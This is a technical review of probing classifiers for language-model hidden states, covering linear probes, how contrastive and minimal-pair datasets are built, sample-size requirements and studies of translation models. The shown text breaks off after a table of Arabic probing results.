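# Probing the hidden states of language models with contrastive datasets: methods, early studies and limits

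## Hidden states, probes and contrastive datasets

Probing is a way to find out what information a neural network holds about its input. A network that processes text turns each sentence into long lists of numbers. Researchers take these numbers from a trained network and label them with a property of the text, such as whether a noun is singular or plural. They then train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the label from the numbers alone. If the probe does well on text outside its training data, the numbers carry information about the property. The training dataset is contrastive because it must include both text with the property and text without it, or text with different values of the property.

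Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, traces probing to studies in 2015 that trained classifiers on word vectors, followed from 2016 by studies of translation systems and sentence vectors. Probing became necessary because engineers changed how they built language software. Older systems combined features that linguists had defined, such as word classes and syntax trees. Engineers understood these features even when the combination was hard to follow. *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, a blog post by John Hewitt on his 2019 paper with Percy Liang, contrasts these systems with later ones, which combine vectors that no linguist defined.

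### From a sentence to vectors

Most of the studies from 2016 to 2018 examined recurrent networks. A recurrent network goes through a sentence one word at a time and updates a vector as it goes. Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017), in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, give the simplest version:

h_t = tanh(W x_t + U h_(t−1) + b)

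Here x_t is the vector for word number t, W and U are matrices of learned weights, b is a vector of learned constants, and tanh maps every number into the range between −1 and 1. The result, h_t, is the hidden state at word t. It combines the new word with what the previous state retained of earlier words, so the state at "keys" in "The keys are here" depends on "The" and "keys" but not on later words. Gated variants (the GRU and the LSTM) add learned factors between 0 and 1 that set how much of each number in the old state is kept at each step.

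Networks often stack such layers, with each layer taking the states of the layer below as its input. A bidirectional network also reads the text from right to left and joins the two states end to end. Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) probed sentence encoders of this kind in *What you can cram into a single \$&!#\* vector*.

The transformer, the design behind BERT and nearly all current language models, handles the words side by side. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector for each token in a learned table. Every layer then adds two terms to every token's vector. With one letter changed, the formula in Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, is

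h_i^l = h_i^(l−1) + a_i^l + m_i^l

where h_i^l is the hidden state of token i at layer l. The term a_i^l comes from attention. The layer scores how relevant the other tokens are to token i, converts the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds up transformed copies of those tokens' vectors in proportion to the weights. In "The keys to the cabinet are here", this is how information about "keys" can reach "are". The term m_i^l comes from a feed-forward step, two linear maps with a non-linear function between them, which works on each token separately. In a model that predicts the next token, attention covers only token i and the tokens before it, and a last step turns the final token's top-layer state into a probability for every entry in the vocabulary.

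Either design gives one vector per word (or token) per layer. A seven-token sentence in a twelve-layer transformer produces 84 hidden states, not counting the starting vectors. To get one vector for the whole sentence, an experimenter can take the last state, average the states, or keep the largest value at each coordinate.

These vectors are opaque because training adjusts the weights only to improve the output, without assigning a meaning to any coordinate. Hupkes and colleagues tried to interpret individual coordinates in a network with only 15 numbers per hidden state, which they had trained to solve bracketed sums. Two of the values changed sharply whenever the calculation switched from adding to subtracting, but one of them had hardly any influence on the answer. Another value seemed to respond to minus signs and to have other functions. Inspecting individual coordinates misses information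 that is spread over several of them, and it gets harder as the states grow. A model in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) has 2,048 numbers per hidden state.

### The probing procedure

In Belinkov's notation, the original model f maps an input x to an output ŷ, such as a translation, the next word or a sentiment label. The hidden state it computes at layer l is f_l(x). The probe g maps f_l(x) to ẑ, its prediction of a property z. The probing dataset D_P consists of pairs (x, z), such as words in their sentences paired with their parts of speech. When Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues (2017) probed translation systems in *What do Neural Machine Translation Models Learn about Morphology?*, f was the translation system and z was a word's part of speech or its full grammatical tag.

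The experimenter runs the model f on every x in the probing dataset D_P and stores the hidden states. The weights of f stay fixed, since further training could teach f the property being probed. The experimenter then fits the probe g on most of the pairs and measures held-out accuracy, the share of correct predictions on the rest. Belinkov writes the score as PERF(g, f, D_O, D_P), where D_O is the data on which f learned its own task. The notation includes the probe, the model and both datasets because changing any of them may change the score.

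Hewitt's post explains what a probing experiment can test. Researchers are interested in the broad hypothesis that the model, in learning its task, developed some notion of a linguistic property and encodes it in its hidden states. They can't test that directly, so a probing experiment tests a narrower hypothesis. It tests whether a particular family of functions (linear ones, say), trained in a particular way on a particular dataset, can use features of the hidden states to predict the property on held-out examples more accurately than it can from some baseline vectors.

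### Two senses of "contrastive"

In the broad sense, every probing dataset is contrastive, because a classifier needs at least two values to tell apart. *Toward Transparent AI* (2022), a survey of interpretability methods, describes probing as starting with a dataset whose examples vary in the quality of interest. *Contrastive Probing*, part of the documentation for the software library lmprobe, uses "contrastive" in this broad sense. The user supplies positive and negative prompts, and the software labels them 1 and 0. The two lists need not match in topic, length or wording.

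In the strict sense, a contrastive dataset consists of minimal pairs, two inputs that differ only in the property under study. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) uses "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet", which share a subject and a template but differ in one content word that makes the first true and the second false. *SLAM* (2026) applies the idea to grammar, with 46,579 sentence pairs that keep the content constant and vary only the target construction. Grammar can make other differences unavoidable. For example, making "The key is here" plural also requires changing the verb. Some recent datasets use close matches instead of minimal pairs. In the moral-knowledge study, each moral sentence has a neutral partner of similar length, structure and topic.

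Minimal pairs can also be used without a probe. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) explains that benchmarks such as BLiMP pair a grammatical sentence with an ungrammatical one, and a model is credited with the rule if it gives the grammatical one the higher probability. This tests the model's output, whereas probing with minimal pairs examines its hidden states.

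In 2017, Belinkov and colleagues used ordinary annotated text, some from translated TED talks labelled by automatic taggers and some from corpora with gold-standard labels. The Arabic gold data distinguished 42 parts of speech. The researchers did not pair any sentence with a contrasting one, so their study is "contrastive" only in the broad sense.

Other studies from the same period came closer to using contrastive datasets in the strict sense. Ettinger, Elgohary and Resnik (2016), in *Probing for semantic evidence of composition by means of simple classification tasks*, contrasted "the professor recommended the student" with "the student recommended the professor", so that a classifier could not succeed by detecting a particular word. Conneau and colleagues replaced a noun or verb in some sentences and had the probe separate altered sentences from intact ones, but they never included both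 versions of the same sentence, so their data contained no strict pairs.

### Two ways to fit a linear probe

A linear probe classifies a hidden state using a weighted sum of its coordinates. Its score is w · h + b, where h is the hidden state f_l(x), w is a vector with one weight per coordinate, b is a constant, and the dot means multiplying matching coordinates and adding the products. For a hidden state with 2,048 coordinates, the probe has 2,049 parameters. The moral-knowledge study fits that many parameters on only 64 examples at a time, so it also checks whether the resulting directions stay stable when the sample changes.

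Logistic regression turns the score into a probability that the example has the property:

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

The function σ takes values between 0 and 1 and equals one half when the score is zero. Training adjusts w and b to reduce the average loss. The loss is −log p for an example with the property and −log(1 − p) for one without it, so it is large when the probe is confident and wrong.

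The difference in means needs no such search. If μ⁺ is the average hidden state of the positive examples and μ⁻ that of the negative ones, the direction is

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used the direction θ on simple true and false statements, such as claims about which country a city is in, and turned it into a probe with the formula p = σ(θ · h). This formula puts the boundary at θ · h = 0, which suits states centred on their average. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) instead sets the boundary halfway between the two class means along θ.

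### A worked example

The following values are invented for a model whose hidden states have only two coordinates. The probing dataset contains the singular and plural forms of two nouns. The last two columns give w · h for two choices of w.

| Word | Label | Hidden state | Score with w = (2, 0) | Score with w = (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| key | singular | (1, 2) | 2 | 4 |
| dog | singular | (2, 0) | 4 | 4 |
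| keys | plural | (3, 2) | 6 | 8 |
| dogs | plural | (4, 0) | 8 | 8 |

The plural states average (3.5, 1) and the singular states average (1.5, 1), so the difference in means is (2, 0). The halfway score is 5, which corresponds to a threshold of 2.5 on the first coordinate. Both singular states fall below this threshold and both plural states fall above it. The second coordinate represents the topic, with a value of 2 for "key" and "keys" and 0 for "dog" and "dogs". It cancels out of the difference in means because each noun appears once in the singular and once in the plural. The difference between plural and singular is also exactly (2, 0) within each pair.

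If we keep only half the data, with "key" as the singular and "dogs" as the plural, the dataset is still contrastive in the broad sense. But the difference in means becomes (3, −2), which mixes number with topic, and the halfway point is a score of 5.5. The probe classifies its two training words correctly but gets the two omitted words wrong. It labels "keys", which scores 5, as singular and "dog", which scores 6, as plural.

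Logistic regression on all four words gives another direction. Marks and Tegmark point out that when a linear boundary can separate the classes, logistic regression converges to the one with the widest margin. Here that boundary has direction (2, 1) and threshold 6. Every singular scores 4 and every plural 8, a cleaner split than the difference in means gives. But (2, 1) is not the direction in which a state moves when a noun becomes plural, because the topic also shifts the first coordinate a little ("dog" has 2 where "key" has 1), and the probe's weight on the second coordinate cancels that shift.

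Marks and Tegmark consider this tilt a flaw, because they want the direction that represents the property itself. To classify new data from the same distribution as the training data, however, they also tilt the direction, using p = σ(θ · Σ⁻¹h), where Σ is the covariance of the states around their class means. This is linear discriminant analysis. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) treats the freedom to tilt as an advantage of logistic regression, which can separate the classes better when the difference between their means is not the best direction for doing so. The choice of method should depend on whether one wants a good classifier or a good estimate of the direction that represents the property.

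Both methods remain in use. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) runs them side by side. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) compares four probes on true and false statements. Logistic regression and a linear support vector machine (another widest-margin method) were the most accurate, the difference in means was reasonably accurate, and a small neural network did worse.

### What early authors inferred from success and failure

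Belinkov collects the conclusions that early authors drew from probe scores, which they worded quite differently. Belinkov and colleagues took the probe's performance as a proxy for the *quality* of the hidden states. Conneau and colleagues concluded that if a classifier recovers the tense of the main verb, the encoder stores *readable* tense information. Ettinger and colleagues spoke of *extractability*. Hupkes and colleagues similarly assumed that if a network computes something or keeps track of it, it should be extractable from the hidden states, and they took high accuracy as a sign that the network does compute it.

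A probe's failure seemed to show that the information was absent. Hupkes and colleagues say that low accuracy suggests the hidden state does not represent the property. Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016) were more careful in *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*. They wrote that if no classifier can predict a property from the vector, the vector does not encode it, or does not encode it in a useful way.

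A small experiment by Ettinger and colleagues included both failed and successful probes. They trained logistic regression on 1,000 sentences to tell whether "school" was the one acting or the one acted upon, and tested it on 500 more. With two methods that average word vectors, accuracy was about 48 and 49 percent, no better than guessing. With Skip-Thought, a recurrent sentence encoder, it was 91 percent. We can conclude that the averaged vectors lack this information, but mainly because of how they are built. Averaging discards word order, so swapping the two nouns leaves the vector unchanged. The success is harder to interpret because, as Ettinger and colleagues noted, simple order cues could solve sentences this plain. The 91 percent may therefore reflect word order more than information about who did what.

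Adi and colleagues unexpectedly found that a classifier could often predict a sentence's length from the average of its word vectors. It chose the correct one of eight length ranges 45 to 65 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for always choosing the most common range. They attributed this largely to the norm of the averaged vector. Word-vector coordinates scatter around zero, so averaging more vectors tends to produce a smaller norm, which makes sentence length recoverable as a by-product of averaging.

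Hupkes and colleagues chose a linear probe because it should only read information out, without doing complex computation. They thought a more complex probe might pick up features that the network does not use. This reasoning goes beyond whether information can be extracted, because it assumes that a linear probe finds features the network does use. Later work disputed that assumption, as well as the inference that a property is encoded if the probe scores highly. Bau Lab's *Tutorial*, a course page on interpretability, now teaches a narrower reading, that high accuracy shows a simple linear function can extract the information but does not prove that the model uses it.

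## How contrastive probing datasets are built

In the worked example, the probe trained on "key" and "dogs" failed because number and topic varied together. The same problem can occur in a dataset of 100,000 sentences. For instance, long sentences tend to have deep syntax trees, so a probe that seems to detect tree depth may only be detecting length. Dataset builders must therefore decide which differences between the classes to remove and which to leave in. They can label existing text, select or generate sentences to a specification, or alter existing sentences in one respect.

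### Labelling existing text

The easiest method is to take ordinary sentences and label them by hand or with an automatic tool, as Belinkov and colleagues did for translation systems in 2017. This method controls almost nothing, so length, vocabulary, topic and style vary as they do in real text. The results are therefore more likely to apply to real text, but any of these properties may also vary with the label.

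Conneau and colleagues built five of their ten tasks this way and then added restrictions. They took sentences of 5 to 28 words from the Toronto Book Corpus and ran them through the Stanford Parser, which assigns word classes and syntax trees. They used its output to get the tense of the main verb, the number of its subject (singular or plural), the number of its object, the depth of the tree, and the sequence of phrases just below the top of the tree (for example, adverb phrase, noun phrase, verb phrase).

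For tense and number, Conneau et al. (2018) let no target word appear in more than one of the training, validation and test sets. If "sensed" is a main verb in training, it is never the main verb of a test sentence, so memorising a list of past-tense verbs doesn't help. For tree depth, they sampled sentences so that depth was no longer correlated with length, and one of their examples has 22 tokens but a depth of only 5. A classifier given only the sentence length chose the right depth 18.1 percent of the time, barely better than the 17.9 percent achieved by always choosing the most common depth.

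Automatic labels contain errors. Conneau and colleagues used a parser to label their sentences, and one of them, who had linguistic training, checked 200 test sentences per task and found 84 to 88 percent of the labels correct. One of the encoders they tested had been trained to write out parse trees produced by the same parser. A probe on its vectors scored 95.1 percent on subject number, although only 88 percent of the checked labels for that task were correct. The researchers concluded that the encoder had learned to copy the parser's mistakes.

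Even when the training and test sets share no target words, the rest of the sentence still contains a good deal of information about the label. In 95.2 percent of the test sentences for the tense task, the main verb's tense was also the most common tense in the sentence. A probe can therefore do well on this task without identifying the main verb.

### Selecting and generating sentences

Adi and colleagues needed no tagger for their three tasks, because a program can compute the labels directly from the text. They took 200,000 sentences from Wikipedia and used 150,000 for training and 25,000 each for development and testing.

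The length task is to predict which of eight ranges a sentence's word count falls in, from 5–8 words up to 34–70. The classes are only roughly balanced, with 5,182 test sentences in the largest and 1,084 in the smallest.

In the word-content task, the probe receives a sentence vector and a word vector joined end to end, and has to decide whether the word occurs in the sentence. The dataset pairs each sentence with one word that it contains and one that it doesn't. Adi and colleagues found that when the absent word could be any word in the corpus, the classifiers tended to memorise which words were usually positive and which were usually negative, without comparing word and sentence. They therefore chose each negative word from those that served as a positive example for some other sentence. Every negative word is then also positive at least once, though not necessarily as often as it is negative.

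The word-order task adds a second word vector to the probe's input, and the probe decides which of the two words comes first in the sentence. The negative example uses the same sentence and the same two words, but gives the words to the probe in the opposite order. Random guessing is correct 50 percent of the time.

Adi and colleagues compared averaged word vectors with an LSTM autoencoder, a network trained to compress a sentence into one vector and rebuild the sentence from it. Both methods produced vectors of 100 to 1,000 numbers, and the probes were networks with one hidden layer. In predicting sentence length, the autoencoder scored between 82 and 87 percent once its vectors were large enough, well above the averaged vectors. On word content, small averaged vectors (100 or 300 numbers) beat the autoencoder by a wide margin. On word order, the largest autoencoder reached 91 percent, and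 the averaged vectors still reached 70 percent even though they contain no order information.

To find out where the 70 percent came from, the researchers removed the sentence vector and trained the probe on the two word vectors alone. Accuracy fell by only about three points, because the probe had mostly learned which words usually precede others in English. The autoencoder's score dropped much further without the sentence vector, so its vectors did contain the word order of the particular sentence. A second control shuffled the words of every sentence before encoding it. The averaged vectors then fell to chance on word order, while the autoencoder's results hardly changed. Skip-Thought, the encoder that had done well in the "school" experiment, did depend on natural word order, and its score fell from 82.1 to 68.2 percent on length and from 81.1 to 76.5 percent on order.

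Word order in this sense is still a surface property. Ettinger and colleagues proposed generating sentences to test for information about who does what to whom. In their illustration, the professor does the recommending in the positive examples but not in the negatives, which use the same key words. For example, "the school hired the researcher that the professor recommended" is positive, while "the school hired the professor that the researcher recommended" is negative and uses the same nine words. Other sentences are counterexamples to the rule that the noun next to the verb is the one acting. "The professor that liked the school recommended the researcher" contains the string "the school recommended", although the professor does the recommending.

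The dataset handles negation in a similar way. If only the negative sentences contained "not", a probe could succeed by detecting that word, so both classes contain "not" but differ in what it negates. In one class, the professor "did not like the school" but still recommends the researcher, while in the other, the professor liked the school and "did not recommend the researcher".

Generated sentences differ only in the features their designer thought to vary, in this case active and passive voice, relative clauses and the position of negation. Their plausibility is also hard to control. Ettinger and colleagues thought implausible sentences might be an advantage, because people can understand "blue giraffes interrogate the apple" although the phrase is unlikely to appear in any encoder's training data. In *Assessing Composition in Sentence Vector Representations* (2018), Ettinger, Elgohary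 and colleagues went on to build a generator that produces sentences meeting given syntactic, semantic and lexical constraints.

### Altering a sentence

Altering real sentences keeps more of the variety of natural text. Conneau and colleagues did this in three tasks. In the simplest, a program swaps two neighbouring words chosen at random, so "What are you doing out there?" can become "What you are doing out there?" The probe has to tell the altered sentences from the intact ones.

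Swapping words makes a sentence ungrammatical without changing its vocabulary or length, so a probe cannot use either to recognise the altered sentences. Ungrammatical sentences from a different source, such as essays by language learners, could have differed in both. A classifier given only the sentence length scored 50.6 percent, one given weighted word counts scored 49.5, and a probe on averaged word vectors scored 50.8. The two classes are also the same size. If there were nine intact sentences for every altered one, a probe could score 90 percent by always answering "intact". One clue remains, because a swap tends to create rare word pairs. A classifier that counted pairs of neighbouring words scored 63.8 percent.

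The replaced-word task removes this clue too. It replaces a random noun or verb with another, which is chosen so that the pairs it forms with its neighbours are about as frequent as the original pairs. In one example, "ploy" becomes "spoonful", and the sentence ends "if it was real or a spoonful". No replacement word appears in more than one of the training, validation and test sets. The classifier based on word pairs scored 39.9 percent on this task, below chance.

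The inverted-clause task uses sentences made of two joined clauses and swaps the clauses in half of the sentences. In "They might be only memories, but I can still feel each one", for example, the clause about feeling moves to the front and the clause about memories to the end, with "but" still between them. The researchers balanced the lengths of the clauses because a probe might otherwise have detected the swapped sentences from the position of the longer clause.

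Random alterations sometimes produce good sentences. Replacing "cork" with "onion" gave "He pulled out the large round onion and saw the amber balm inside", which is no less natural than the original. To measure how often this happens, Conneau and colleagues had crowd workers judge 1,000 sentences from each of the three tasks. The majority judgment matched the label for 98 percent of the swapped-word sentences, 85 percent of the inverted clauses and 81.2 percent of the replaced words.

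### Scores on the ten tasks

The two remaining tasks adapt those of Adi and colleagues so that the probe needs only a sentence vector. In one, the probe predicts which of six ranges the sentence's length falls in. In the other, it predicts which of 1,000 medium-frequency words the sentence contains, and each sentence contains exactly one of them. Every task has 100,000 training sentences and 10,000 each for validation and testing.

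Conneau and colleagues compared three encoder designs. Two were bidirectional LSTMs, one using the last state as the sentence vector and the other taking the largest value at each coordinate across all states. The third was a convolutional network, which combines neighbouring words through learned filters. They trained each design separately on each of seven tasks: rebuilding the sentence, translating it into French, translating it into German, translating it into Finnish, writing out its parse tree, predicting the next sentence, and judging whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. They also tested each design with random weights. All the encoders started from the same pretrained word vectors.

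The table gives the accuracy, in percent, for the LSTM with max pooling. The last column gives the percentage of labels that people confirmed, or 100 where a program can compute the answer exactly.

| What the probe predicts | Averaged word vectors | Untrained LSTM | LSTM trained on French translation | Labels confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length (6 classes) | 66.6 | 73.3 | 80.1 | 100 |
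| Word contained (1,000 classes) | 91.6 | 88.8 | 58.3 | 100 |
| Tree depth (8 classes) | 37.1 | 46.2 | 51.7 | 84.0 |
| Top phrases (20 classes) | 68.1 | 71.8 | 81.9 | 84.0 |
| Swapped words | 50.8 | 70.6 | 73.7 | 98.0 |
| Tense of main verb | 89.1 | 89.2 | 89.5 | 85.0 |
| Number of subject | 82.1 | 85.8 | 90.3 | 88.0 |
| Number of object | 79.8 | 81.9 | 89.1 | 86.5 |
| Replaced word | 54.2 | 73.3 | 73.2 | 81.2 |
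| Inverted clauses | 54.8 | 68.3 | 75.4 | 85.0 |

Conneau and colleagues describe all the sets as balanced, but the length set can't be exactly balanced. They report that always choosing the most common class is correct for 20 percent of its examples, whereas six equal classes would give 16.7 percent.

Training on translation improved scores for phrase structure and for the grammatical number of subjects and objects, but it made individual words harder to recover. Scores on word content, the task that tests for individual words, still best predicted how useful an encoder would be in practice. They correlated positively with performance on every applied task tested, including sentiment classification and paraphrase detection. Most of the correlations for sentence length were negative.

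The untrained network detects replaced words as well as the trained one does, although its recurrent weights are random. The pretrained word vectors contain some information about meaning, but averaging them gives only 54.2 percent. Conneau and colleagues suspected that the network's design was responsible and looked at its errors. The untrained network's probe labeled 83 percent of the sentences as altered, when about half were. The trained network's 73 percent is therefore no evidence that learning to translate taught it to detect odd words, however carefully the researchers matched the word pairs. Comparing it only with the averaged vectors would have suggested that training added 19 points.

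The probes in the table are small neural networks, except for word content, where logistic regression did better. Logistic regression came close on the other tasks, but for the translation-trained LSTM it scored more than three points lower than the neural network on tree depth, replaced words and inverted clauses, the tasks that arguably require the subtlest linguistic knowledge.

### Grammatical and ungrammatical pairs

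A random swap breaks a sentence in an arbitrary place, so testing a particular rule of grammar requires pairs in which one sentence breaks only that rule. *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) contains 67 sets of 1,000 such pairs for English, grouped under 12 phenomena. For example, it pairs "Many girls insulted themselves" with "Many girls insulted herself", and "Rachelle had bought that chair" with "Rachelle had bought that chairs".

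Linguists wrote a template for each set, and a program filled it from a vocabulary of over 3,000 items annotated with their grammatical properties. The two sentences in a pair contain the same number of vocabulary items and differ in one item or, in some sets, only in word order. The words and part of the structure vary from pair to pair. To validate the labels, 20 people chose the better sentence in each of five pairs from every set. The majority choice matched the intended answer 96.4 percent of the time, and individual choices matched it 88.6 percent of the time.

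Warstadt and colleagues built the pairs to compare sentence probabilities without interference from length and word frequency. GPT-2, the best model they tested in 2019, gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability in 81.5 percent of pairs. They preferred comparing probabilities to training a classifier because a classifier, like a probe, may learn about grammaticality from its training labels, which makes it impossible to tell how much the encoder contributed.

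Templates bring back the problem of unnatural text. Warstadt and colleagues acknowledged sentences like "Sam ran around some glaciers", but argued that both sentences in a pair are equally implausible, so the difference in probability still comes from the grammar. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) objects that the templates often produce sentences with little structural diversity as well as implausible meanings. Pairing controls for implausibility but doesn't add structural diversity, so a probe that succeeds on one set may have learned a rule that holds only for that template.

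### How many examples a probe needs

Ettinger and colleagues trained probes on 1,000 sentences and Conneau and colleagues on 100,000. In *On the data requirements of probing*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) concluded that the dataset size needed depends on the comparison one wants to make, such as whether a property is easier to extract from one encoder than from another.

They measured statistical power, the probability that an experiment detects a difference that really exists, and aimed for the usual 0.8. The test they used, McNemar's, looks only at test examples that one probe gets right and the other gets wrong. If n₁ examples favour the first probe and n₂ the second, the statistic is

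χ² = (n₁ − n₂)² / (n₁ + n₂)

and a value above 3.84 counts as significant at the 5 percent level. Suppose the two accuracies differ by d, and the probes disagree on a share q of M test examples. Then n₁ − n₂ = dM and n₁ + n₂ = qM, so χ² = Md²/q. Halving the gap between the probes therefore quadruples the number of test examples needed. For a power of 0.8, the expected value of Md²/q has to be about 7.85 rather than 3.84, to allow for chance. If the probes disagree on 20 percent of the examples and differ by three points, this works out at roughly 1,700 test examples.

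Zhu and colleagues' experiments fit this calculation. They first compared BERT with a copy they had damaged by further training on scrambled text. The gap on the swapped-word task was about 13 points, and 256 test examples were enough to detect it. They then compared BERT with averaged GloVe word vectors on tense. That gap was about three points, and detecting it took 4,096 test examples; 1,024 were too few. They used four training examples for each test example, so the two test sets that were large enough had training sets of 1,024 and 16,384 sentences.

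More data doesn't always settle a comparison between probes. Logistic regression and a small neural network differed by only one or two points when detecting swapped words from BERT's hidden states. Zhu and colleagues concluded that even 16,384 test examples gave no evidence of a real difference between them.

Zhu and colleagues also derived a formula that recommends a training size from a small pilot study. It recommends between 17,000 and 50,000 training examples for the 13-point gap and between 158,000 and 4.6 million for the three-point gap, far more than the experiments needed. The formula depends on the number of possible probes, which they appear to have undercounted. A logistic probe on BERT has 769 parameters, each with 2³² possible values, so there are (2³²)⁷⁶⁹ possible probes, but they used 2³² × 769. Correcting this would make the recommendations about 350 times larger, so the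 measured results are a better guide to training size.

By this estimate, the 500 test sentences of Ettinger and colleagues were more than enough to distinguish 91 percent from 48 percent. The 10,000 test sentences of Conneau and colleagues are enough to detect differences of about one point, but not the 0.1-point difference between the trained and untrained networks on replaced words. These estimates assume that the examples are independent. A thousand pairs from one BLiMP template share much of their structure, so they provide less evidence than a thousand unrelated sentences.

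### Training on damaged text, testing on careful pairs

Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, combine several of these methods to find out whether language models represent grammaticality separately from probability. An ungrammatical sentence can be more probable than a grammatical one. For example, people often make the mistake in "The key to the cabinets are on the table", and that sentence is probably more common than many long, unusual grammatical ones.

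One dataset contains sentences from the *Wall Street Journal* and Project Gutenberg books, paired with damaged versions. From 50,000 collected sentences, a program made each damaged version by inserting one to five random words, deleting one to five words, or shuffling five neighbouring tokens. Deletion, for example, turned "They allowed this country to be credible" into "They allowed to be credible". Sentences too short for their assigned change were excluded. Most pairs aren't minimal, because insertion and deletion also change the length and vocabulary. Claude Opus 4.6, used as a judge on a sample of 5,000 sentences of each kind, accepted 93.72 percent of the originals and 6.28 percent of the damaged sentences.

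The original study used two OLMo, two Llama and two Gemma models with one to nine billion parameters, none of them trained to follow instructions. The researchers took the hidden state at the last token of each sentence, usually the punctuation mark, and fitted a logistic regression at every layer. They kept the layer whose regression did best on held-out damaged text, generally one in the middle of the model.

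The important step is that they tested the probe on other people's data. A probe that had learned only to spot stray words would be of little use on BLiMP, where nothing is stray. They also used CoLA, a collection of acceptable and unacceptable sentences, and SyntaxGym, a set of grammar tests. For comparison, they scored each sentence of T tokens by the model's average log-probability per token:

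(1/T) Σ log p(w_t | w_1, …, w_(t−1))

The results for BLiMP include the share of pairs in which the grammatical sentence scores higher. The results for all three benchmarks include the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen acceptable sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen unacceptable one (0.5 is chance). The ranges below cover the 95 percent confidence intervals of all six models.

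| Benchmark | Sentence probability | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| BLiMP, pairs correct | 75–80% | 80–88% |
| BLiMP, AUC | 0.58–0.62 | 0.71–0.79 |
| CoLA, AUC | 0.62–0.70 | 0.74–0.82 |
| SyntaxGym, AUC | 0.49–0.56 | 0.55–0.71 |

The probe's advantage is larger when the sentences are unrelated. This is expected, because rare words lower a sentence's probability whether or not it is grammatical, and only pairing cancels their effect. Within pairs, the advantage ranges from 13 points for the larger Gemma model to about one point for OLMo-3. The probability baseline may also be weak. GPT-2 scored 81.5 percent in 2019 with whole-sentence probabilities, more than any of these newer models scored with the average per token. The probe also learned from tens of thousands of labelled sentences, while the probability baseline used none.

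Random insertions and deletions often produce nonsense as well as bad grammar, so the probe might have learned to detect nonsense. Wang and colleagues tested this with grammatical pairs that differ only in plausibility, such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle". The probe did much worse than sentence probability on these pairs, which suggests that it responds mainly to grammar. Its scores also correlated only weakly or moderately with probability (0.09 to 0.47, depending on the model and benchmark), and adding the probability to the probe's input did not consistently improve the results.

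The researchers also trained probes on BLiMP, and these reached an AUC of 0.97 or 0.98 on the damaged text. Crude damage is evidently much easier to detect than a violation of a single rule, so a high score on held-out damaged sentences would have been weak evidence by itself that a probe could detect such violations.

The English-trained probe worked to some extent in other languages. With the larger Gemma model, the probe's AUC on Swedish sentences was 0.83, compared with 0.66 for sentence probability. On Chinese pairs, the probe was right 75 percent of the time and sentence probability 62 percent. But on Dutch pairs, sentence probability was more accurate in all four models tested. It was also more accurate in all six models on two of BLiMP's English phenomena, ellipsis and the agreement of words like "themselves" with the nouns they refer to.

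## Belinkov and colleagues' probes of translation models

A neural translation system trains on sentences and their translations, without any grammatical labels. If its hidden states contain grammatical information, the system must have learned it through translating, or the information must already be present in the words. Researchers probed translation systems to find out how much grammatical information the hidden states contain and in which parts of the system.

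In *Does String-Based Neural MT Learn Source Syntax?* (2016), Shi, Padhi and Knight asked whether a translation model learns the syntax of its source sentences. "String-based" means that the model receives a sentence as a flat sequence of words, with no syntax tree. They used hidden states from the encoder, the half of the model that processes the source sentence, to predict syntactic properties of the English source. According to Chang and Rafferty's *Encodings of Source Syntax* (2020), Shi and colleagues' main result was that the encoder's states contain information even about full parses of the source sentences.

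In 2017, Belinkov and colleagues applied the approach to morphology, the way a word's form reflects its grammatical role. The German verb "empfängt" ("receives"), for example, is tagged as a finite verb in the third person singular, present tense and indicative mood. Arabic and Czech words take many more forms than English ones, so each form appears less often in a translation model's training data.

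### The 2017 experiment

For each language pair, Belinkov and colleagues trained a translation model on TED talks. The model had a two-layer LSTM encoder and a two-layer LSTM decoder, which generated the translation. The decoder used attention, which gave it a weighted average of all the encoder's states at each output word. After 20 passes through the data, the researchers froze the version with the lowest loss on development data.

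Each word's hidden state h had 500 numbers, and the probe was a network with one hidden layer:

p = softmax(W₂ · ReLU(W₁h + b₁) + b₂)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and softmax turns the scores into one probability per tag. The hidden layer was as wide as the encoder's state. For the full set of Arabic tags, the probe has about 1.2 million parameters. A linear probe scored lower but showed similar trends. Researchers later argued at length over which kind of probe to use.

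| Source language | Parts of speech | Full morphological tags | Gold labels | Automatic tagger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 42 | 1,969 | Arabic Treebank | MADAMIRA |
| German | 54 | 214 | Tiger corpus | LoPar |
| French | 33 | not tested | none | TreeTagger |
| Czech | 368 | not tested | none | TreeTagger |

The gold training sets contained half a million Arabic words and 0.9 million German words. The automatic taggers labelled the TED talks, which gave two to five million training words per language. These labels include the taggers' mistakes, just as Conneau and colleagues' labels include their parser's mistakes. Scores can't be compared across languages, because choosing among 368 Czech tags is much harder than choosing among 33 French ones.

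### Words and characters

Belinkov and colleagues compared a word-based translator, which looks up one learned vector per word, with a character-based translator, which computes each word's vector from its spelling using a convolutional network. The rest of the encoder had the same design in both systems. The table gives the probe's accuracy on parts of speech, in percent, and the translator's BLEU score, which measures the overlap between its output and human translations on a scale from 0 to 100. Each cell gives the word-based result first, then the character-based one.

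| Translator | Gold tags | Automatic tags | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic to English | 80.31 / 93.66 | 89.62 / 95.35 | 24.7 / 28.4 |
| Arabic to Hebrew | 78.20 / 92.48 | 88.33 / 94.66 | 9.9 / 10.7 |
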